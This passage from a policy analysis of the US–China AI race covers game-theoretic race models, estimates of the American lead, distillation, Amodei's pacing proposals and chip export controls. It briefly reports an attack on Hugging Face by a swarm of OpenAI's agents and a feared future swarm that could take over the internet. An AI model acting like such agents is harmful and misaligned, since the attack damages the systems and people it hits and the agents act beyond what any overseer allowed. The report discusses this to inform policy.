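The formula also assumes that there will always be another round. If a country can win permanent dominance before its rival reacts, the punishment never comes, and no value of d makes restraint worthwhile. The possibility that the race will end has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose a government gives the next round 90% of the weight of the present one, but sees a 40% chance that the race will be over by then. Its effective d is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is high enough to sustain restraint if detection takes one round,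 but too low if it takes two. A government that expects self-improving AI to produce a final winner soon therefore has little reason to keep its word.

### Hidden progress and distrust

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the same problem in more detail. Fudenberg and Koh write about two companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a rate g below that maximum. When the better of the two companies' models is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

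The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disasters would strike if both companies raced. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. When it is above (1 − g)α, joint pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these cutoffs, which are 0.5 and 1 when g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, both are equilibria. In this middle range, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing regardless loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

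Pacing in the middle range also needs prompt detection, because laboratories often have stronger models in-house than those they have released. A company that hides its progress for long enough can build a lead that outweighs the later punishment. With the same parameters, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable detection delay of about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. The units are abstract, but the comparison suggests that detection must be much faster when rivals see less danger.

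In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, stopping is permanent, and a company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both companies race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm, because each company loses less by waiting and may prefer to stop second. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes stable again.

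### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

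A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

In the first information case, no team knows any capability, including its own. A laboratory may, for example, know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

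In the second case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The danger comes from weak teams, because strong teams expect to win even if they take precautions.

In the third case, all capabilities are public. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by D and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just below s − D. Winning would then be worth about s − D to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and it never needs more than 1. Its safety is min(1, D/e), as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

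The table works this out for a lead of D = 0.3.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

At e = 0.5, for example, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to draw level. Winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win at a safety of 0.6, so it has no reason to try. With the same lead, the leader can keep complete safety or very little, depending on how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

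Armstrong and colleagues find that enmity always increases the danger, additional teams usually increase it, and information often does. The percentages below follow from their formulas with μ = 2, which means the greatest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
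|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking less care over safety would help it win. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all the others to be weaker still. When capabilities are public, a close contest between the two best teams is enough to make the winner dangerous.

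Both findings have exceptions. When μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and information is private, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak. When μ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

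### Adding a third player

The original model allows any number of teams but no agreements between them. The following example extends it. Three players have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead of the second player, so its safety level is 0.3. The third player is 0.7 behind the leader, which would allow the leader a safety level of up to 0.7, so the third player adds no further limit.

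If the first two players agree not to overtake each other, and each can trust the other to comply, only the third player limits how much safety the leader can choose. Safety rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 30%. Removing the rest of the risk would require the third player to join the agreement or become less hostile. If its enmity were 0.7 or less, the leader could choose complete safety.

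A pact between the two strongest players would thus achieve a great deal, at least at first, even if the third stayed out. But pacing their development would narrow their lead over the third player. If the third player's capability rose to 0.5 while the leader's stayed at 0.9, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.4, so the pact may later need to include all three.

### Luck and frustrated laggards

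In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the outcome. How much a lead helps depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A side whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time when m = 5 and more than 99% of the time when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, D/e), which confirms the earlier result, and the laggard's safety approaches 1 − e times that figure.

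Luck generally makes a race safer, because a country has less reason to cut corners if doing so may not bring victory. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the main simulation, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, it mostly helps weak countries see that they are too far behind to compete.

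Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a historical case in which secrecy sped up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In the space race, a public demonstration rather than secrecy sped up the competition, as the Sputnik satellite pushed the United States to accelerate its own programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

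If scaling laws continue to hold, an advantage in compute will make the AI race more decisive and make it more dangerous for rivals to know that the race is close. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can help states that are able to make agreements, because each side can respond to what the other does. Data showing that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit may therefore help, even if data showing that it has almost caught up do not.

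*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states whose understanding of a technology grows over time. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker and safer version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A laggard holds back if it has little chance of success or does not much mind losing. But a hostile laggard that is capable enough to win by gambling will deploy early, and it may become more careful if it catches up. A wide gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie, so a larger lead does not always mean more safety.

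Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had chosen it. How people play a game is only a rough guide to how governments act, because governments have advisers and far more at stake.

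Safety research can also increase the total risk, because a modest improvement in safety can make a dangerous technology seem acceptable. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, when enmity is low, neither side deploys its most powerful version, whether it is ahead or behind, if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. When enmity is high, states are more likely to deploy anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

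A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact, which needs no outside enforcer. When the rewards for technological dominance are high, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Several laboratories

Competitors within a country also affect the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the share of compute that all of them spend on making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

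Gan distinguishes two reasons why a laboratory hurries. It wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research.

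When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Adding more laboratories makes each one race harder.

If laboratories published all their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. But Gan points out that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Slowing the race among American companies this way could therefore reduce the American lead over China, which would give the US government a reason to oppose it.

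### When restraint fails

In these models, restraint fails or weakens under the following conditions:

- Racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the players meet only once.
- Rivals discover cheating too slowly, so that d^k is less than (T − R)/(T − P).
- One side expects to win for good before the other can respond.
- A country believes that its rival will race whatever it does, so that its own restraint would not prevent a disaster.
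- The leader's margin is smaller than the enmity between the rivals (D < e).
- Cutting corners reliably buys victory, as it does in a highly decisive race.
- A hostile laggard is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by gambling.
- A capable and hostile country remains outside the agreement.
- An agreement requires safety measures but leaves each side free to develop as fast as it likes.

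The race models also leave out much that matters for AI. Most have a single prize, which one side wins at the end. But a dual-use AI system earns money and helps an army throughout its development, so a country that slows down loses some of those benefits every month, even if nobody ever wins the race. The models also treat safety mostly as a cost, but a bank or an army may pay more for a reliable system, which gives developers a commercial reason to do some of the safety work.

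Treating each country as one player leaves out the conflicts within it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments face elections and other domestic contests that reward short-term decisions. An American president who wanted restraint would have to impose it on private laboratories, and no single laboratory could commit the country to it. Rivals may also disagree about how likely a disaster is. If one side thinks it is in a stag hunt and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone will not produce an agreement.

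The models also don't include war, although a country that feared losing could attack its rival's data centres instead of trying to overtake it. Most of them end at the first success, but the loser could carry on and its own system could still cause a disaster.

Finally, the condition for repeated play assumes that detection is error-free. With dual-use technology, an innocent commercial data centre may look like a breach. If each side responds to any apparent violation by racing forever, and each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agreement will last 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats.

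## What a lead is worth and how far a leader can slow down

Race models represent a lead as a number and victory as a prize. The American lead in AI has recently been a matter of months, and people disagree about whether winning would bring a prize at all. How far the United States could slow down without an agreement depends on what it would lose if its lead shrank and how fast China would catch up.

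### How a few months could be decisive

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. The chips that train a powerful model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, which Amodei expects to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Some copies of the leader's model would do AI research, so a lead of a few months would grow. Other copies would design weapons, break into networks or plan factories. If enough of this work succeeded before the rival had comparable models, the leader could dictate terms to it. In January Amodei thought AI might be building its own successors without human help within one or two years.

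Most of these steps take more time than a leader with a few months' advantage has. AI systems that do research still need compute for their experiments. A new drone needs a factory, and an army has to practise with it. Hacking is the most plausible exception, because an intruder can use a new tool as soon as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that one generation of models can make a large difference, at least against a network that nobody is defending.

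In September Amodei applied the argument to China, writing that a Chinese lead would put Chinese projects in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, replies that the claim omits everything needed to turn a better model into a military victory, including minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines.

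### Could anyone use such a lead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. It could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a lead becomes harder to use as it grows, because rivals have more reason to sabotage it.

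The threat deters only if the rival would notice the bid in time, which is difficult because the same AI can have civilian and military uses. A nervous government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and either mistake could lead to war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. A very large American lead could therefore make Beijing think it was running out of time to act.

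*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the race defeats itself because it risks war and loss of control. It also warns that even if the United States won and kept control of the system, whoever commanded it could override the institutions of American democracy. A supporter of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would carry the same dangers under a less accountable government. That is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it does not show that racing is better than a mutual limit.

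In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States and China are in several contests at once, with no single finish line. Bauschard similarly argues that one country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if Chinese systems could break into American weapons and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

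These objections partly conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a lead could become decisive, since otherwise nobody would risk a war to stop it, while Kahl doubts that such a lead exists. If Kahl is right, a United States that lost a few months would give up some sales and some military advantage, but could win them back. If a lead can be decisive, losing it would be far worse, but the risks of sabotage and of a hurried, poorly controlled system would also be far greater. Supporters of racing often count the harm from losing the lead and leave out these risks.

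### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap in months. They take the best Chinese model and find out when an American model first scored as well. The result depends on the models, tests and dates they choose.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale and dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the average lag on that scale. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions are secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gives the results of that comparison and of a US government study from May 2026.

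Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly a comparison of China with America because Chinese firms publish the strongest open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute made this comparison in a study covered by NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data from METR, an evaluator that scores a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time.

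| Measured by | Comparison | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, combined scale | about 7 | ChinaTalk |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4 to 6 | Hindustan Times |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 | Hindustan Times |
| US government | Chinese and American models | similar to the private tests | Hindustan Times |
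| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 | NDTV |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |

The estimates differ largely because they use different tests. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to, so their models do better on questions already in circulation. Figures from private tests are therefore probably closer to the difference a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

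Release dates understate the American lead, because American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, making it nine months. The size of that addition is a personal estimate.

The gap also changes with every release. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of all other open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the same firm's Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At the start of September, the best open model had trailed by only three points. The gap grew partly because of new American models, but Artificial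 Analysis had also changed its set of tests. Points don't convert directly into months, because the time a point represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving.

Trends are even less reliable than single measurements. Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these rates held, each doubling would cut the lag by 1.6 months, and a lag of 4.4 months would vanish in about 15 months. Two months after Mozilla's report, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might widen to nine months because Chinese firms were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models.

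Public figures' estimates vary even more. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", which agrees well with the measurements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds behind". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out that Huang's proposed remedy was to sell China more Nvidia chips.

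Many claims that China is catching up are about its electricity, engineers and data rather than its models, as Qian shows in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. These are real strengths, but Qian argues that most of them would do little to close the gap during a slowdown. Cheap power, for instance, helps China run less efficient chips but does not replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

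### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and cuts its pace to a fraction r of the old one. Progress can be counted in months of work at the old pace. Each month the follower gains 1 and the leader gains r, so the lead shrinks by 1 − r and lasts

L/(1 − r) months.

Now suppose that a share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. That share slows down with the leader, so the follower gains (1 − d) + dr each month. The lead shrinks by (1 − d) + dr − r, which equals (1 − r)(1 − d), and it lasts

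L/((1 − r)(1 − d)) months.

The table applies the formulas to a lead of eight months. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Leader's pace (r) | Lead lasts, d = 0 | Lead lasts, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 months | 64 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 0.25 | 10.7 months | 21.3 months |
| 0 (a full stop) | 8 months | 16 months |

A leader that works at half pace for 16 months makes eight months of progress, so it delays its own work by eight months, the same as if it had stopped completely for eight months. In general, the leader's total delay before the follower draws level is L/(1 − d), whatever its pace r. The pace affects only how quickly that delay accumulates.

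A cautious government would keep part of its lead in reserve. If it kept three months, the budget in the example would fall from 8 months to 5 with d = 0, and from 16 months to 10 with d = 0.5.

The formulas assume that both sides otherwise keep a steady pace, which automated AI research could change. A follower that started it while the leader was holding back could speed up and close the remaining gap much faster than the table suggests. The follower's government might also spend more to take advantage of the opportunity. But a leader that saw its rival speeding up could return to full pace, so it need not commit to the whole delay in advance.

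### How much China's progress depends on America's

The size of d depends heavily on distillation. American laboratories now spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that distillation is cheaper because the follower collects the finished solutions and trains its own model to imitate them, without running the failed attempts. In one published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

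Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. American security agencies called such efforts "aggressive, malicious", while China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

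ChinaTalk describes how the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The measured lead is about seven months. The institute estimates that distillation accounts for roughly 6.5 months of the difference, and it checked this figure against the limited experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's.

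These figures describe how far distillation has moved China forward, not what share of its monthly progress comes from copying, so d has to be inferred. When the follower draws level, the leader has no better model for it to copy. If China's own compute would leave it 13 months behind the old American path, the United States could therefore delay its work by about 13 months before China drew level. Setting 7/(1 − d) equal to 13 gives a d of about 0.46. Hindustan Times reports a separate estimate from Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, that the gap could almost double without distillation, which implies a d of just under 0.5.

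The true value could be higher. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another, because followers benefit in other ways too. They can buy training data and practice environments a few months later at a fraction of the price, read about methods that American laboratories have already tested, or steal secrets.

The value of d could also be lower, because a follower keeps what it has already copied. A Chinese model that has learned to write code by copying an American one helps Chinese engineers build the next model even if no new American model appears. China's open weights have a similar effect, because any Chinese laboratory can study and distil the best Chinese model without American help. This helps the weaker laboratories more than the strongest one, which has no better Chinese model to copy. But if an American company published the weights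 of a frontier model, Chinese firms could build on all of it at once, and d would rise.

Some people in the Chinese industry see dependence on other companies' models as a trap. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought ByteDance could keep closing the gap through distillation but would struggle to surpass Claude that way. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

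American laboratories are trying to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Laboratories also can't hide the code a model writes or the tools it calls from customers who use it for programming, the area where, in ChinaTalk's view, China has gained most from American models.

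Blocking distillation would widen the visible lead but would not necessarily give the United States more time. If the block worked completely, L would rise towards 13 months while d fell towards zero, so the budget L/(1 − d) would stay at about 13 months. The main benefit would be political, because a government can see a 13-month lead on a chart, whereas the dependence would show only if the United States slowed down.

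The same estimates suggest how much a cap on American compute would shorten the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Halving the compute that American laboratories use for development would reduce their lead by roughly that much. ChinaTalk gives this as one reason the United States could restrict its laboratories without losing first place. However, the estimate is based on past scaling and assumes that China's compute does not grow faster than America's in the meantime.

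ChinaTalk also considers delaying releases without slowing development. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese firms would have nothing newer to copy in that time and might fall further behind by a similar amount. The true American lead could even grow. But capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories, where outsiders would find them harder to follow, so this would not be pacing.

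### Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) centres on using a lead to improve safety. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

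The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
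3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, Amodei describes several levels of ambition for the third step. Governments could ban plainly dangerous uses, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of self-improvement or, hardest of all, slow or pause development in general. Amodei thinks a general slowdown or pause is unlikely in the near future.

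Until there is such an agreement, pacing within democracies will be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, as Amodei writes in a passage that Qian quotes. If American companies slow by more than that lead, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore asks the US government to keep the lead as large as possible. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, lists the measures: a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against unauthorised distillation, and better security at AI companies.

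Amodei's limit is the budget from the arithmetic above, with d set to zero. He also writes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if laboratories used it for research on making models safe. A seven-month lead does not cover a year if China keeps its full pace. With d at 0.46, it covers about 13 months, just enough for one year. Two years would require either a d of at least 0.71, a larger lead, or an agreement with China. The third step is therefore more necessary than its place at the end of the plan suggests.

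In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable because others would go ahead regardless. Semafor summarised the essay's advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down.

Both essays would deny China advanced chips, and neither would have democracies give up first place. Amodei also says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and that current models are a "gold mine" for such work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He mainly changed his view of the danger and of what extra time would be good for.

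### Objections to the plan

Amodei runs a company that benefits if its rivals slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. A common limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the existing ranking, which benefits the leader. In his newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them.

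Anthropic has since accepted some disadvantages on its own. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it delayed training. Its defences against distillation may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, but they also protect its products from cheap imitation, so they are weak evidence of its motives. The training delay is better evidence because it gives OpenAI time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

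Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the proposal. Their support makes it harder to see the proposal as a manoeuvre against Anthropic's competitors, though all the large laboratories could gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Even if the motive is commercial, that matters more to who should enforce a limit than to whether there should be one. The November essay partly addresses Karpf's point about enforcement, since it calls for legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development.

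Others object that any slowdown helps Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. This is a strong objection to a long unilateral pause but a weak one to a short pause, because the estimates above leave room for several months of delay even if China keeps its full pace. A critic who rejects every delay has to believe that the gap is much smaller than the tests show, or that each month of the lead has great military value. Sacks took the second view when he said that "every month counts".

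Qian objects that no lead will ever feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Tests have shown China behind throughout the past year, yet American commentators have described it as catching up. A government could respond by deciding in advance which measurement counts and how much delay a given lead allows. A later government could drop the rule, but it would at least have to explain why.

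In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this plan is far too timid. Häggström supposes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. That is much shorter than even a seven-month lead, so competition with China cannot be the reason for choosing so short a wait. Amodei calls the plan an experiment and a "first small step". Competition with other American laboratories is a likelier explanation for the short wait.

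The second step, in which democracies keep China as far behind as possible, also conflicts with the third, which calls for China's cooperation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and China's state-run Global Times has already called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei could answer that a lead is a bargaining chip as well as a margin of safety. But the United States would then have to be willing to trade part of its lead away, while his essay argues for keeping it as large as possible.

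## Export controls on chips and models

Amodei's plan depends on keeping Chinese developers short of chips so that American developers can slow down without losing their lead. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, though its official aim was to hold back the Chinese armed forces. In June 2026 it also applied export controls to two finished models. Such controls can lengthen the American lead without China's consent, but they may make China less willing to agree to mutual limits.

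### From rule to effect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on dual-use goods. Its control list includes AI chips above a certain performance, whatever their purpose. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832 for both the H100 and the newer H200.

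An exporter needs a licence to send a listed chip to China, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications either with a presumption of denial or case by case. The exporter must also check who will use the chips and for what. Ignoring warning signs is no defence, because the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS can also quickly impose a licence requirement on a single company with an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to the legal publication Just Security.

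After chips are delivered, enforcement depends on company records and slow investigations. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, on suspicion of smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Chinese developers have several ways around the controls. Middlemen can buy chips in a third country and smuggle them into China. A Chinese company can rent time on chips that stay abroad, or design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. It can also buy older chips that the US government still permits.

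Regulators restrict the chip itself because the same chip serves civilian and military work, and they cannot see what runs inside a Chinese data centre. Knowing the buyer helps only a little. The Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military, but all four are large civilian businesses. Blacklists do not stop every sale either. The Straits Times reports that a university with deep ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was already blacklisted. Restricting the chip avoids the need to judge each buyer, but it affects hospitals and carmakers as well as the army.

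### Chip policy from 2022 to mid-2026

The rules of October 7, 2022 restricted both the chips China could buy and the equipment it could use to make its own. BIS described its targets as chips "critical for military advantage". The first version measured how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing those links without reducing processing power. In October 2023, BIS replaced that test with performance density, or performance relative to the chip's size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

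The Biden administration tightened the controls again in its last weeks. BIS widened its reach over foreign-made products in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The rule also added a control on the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

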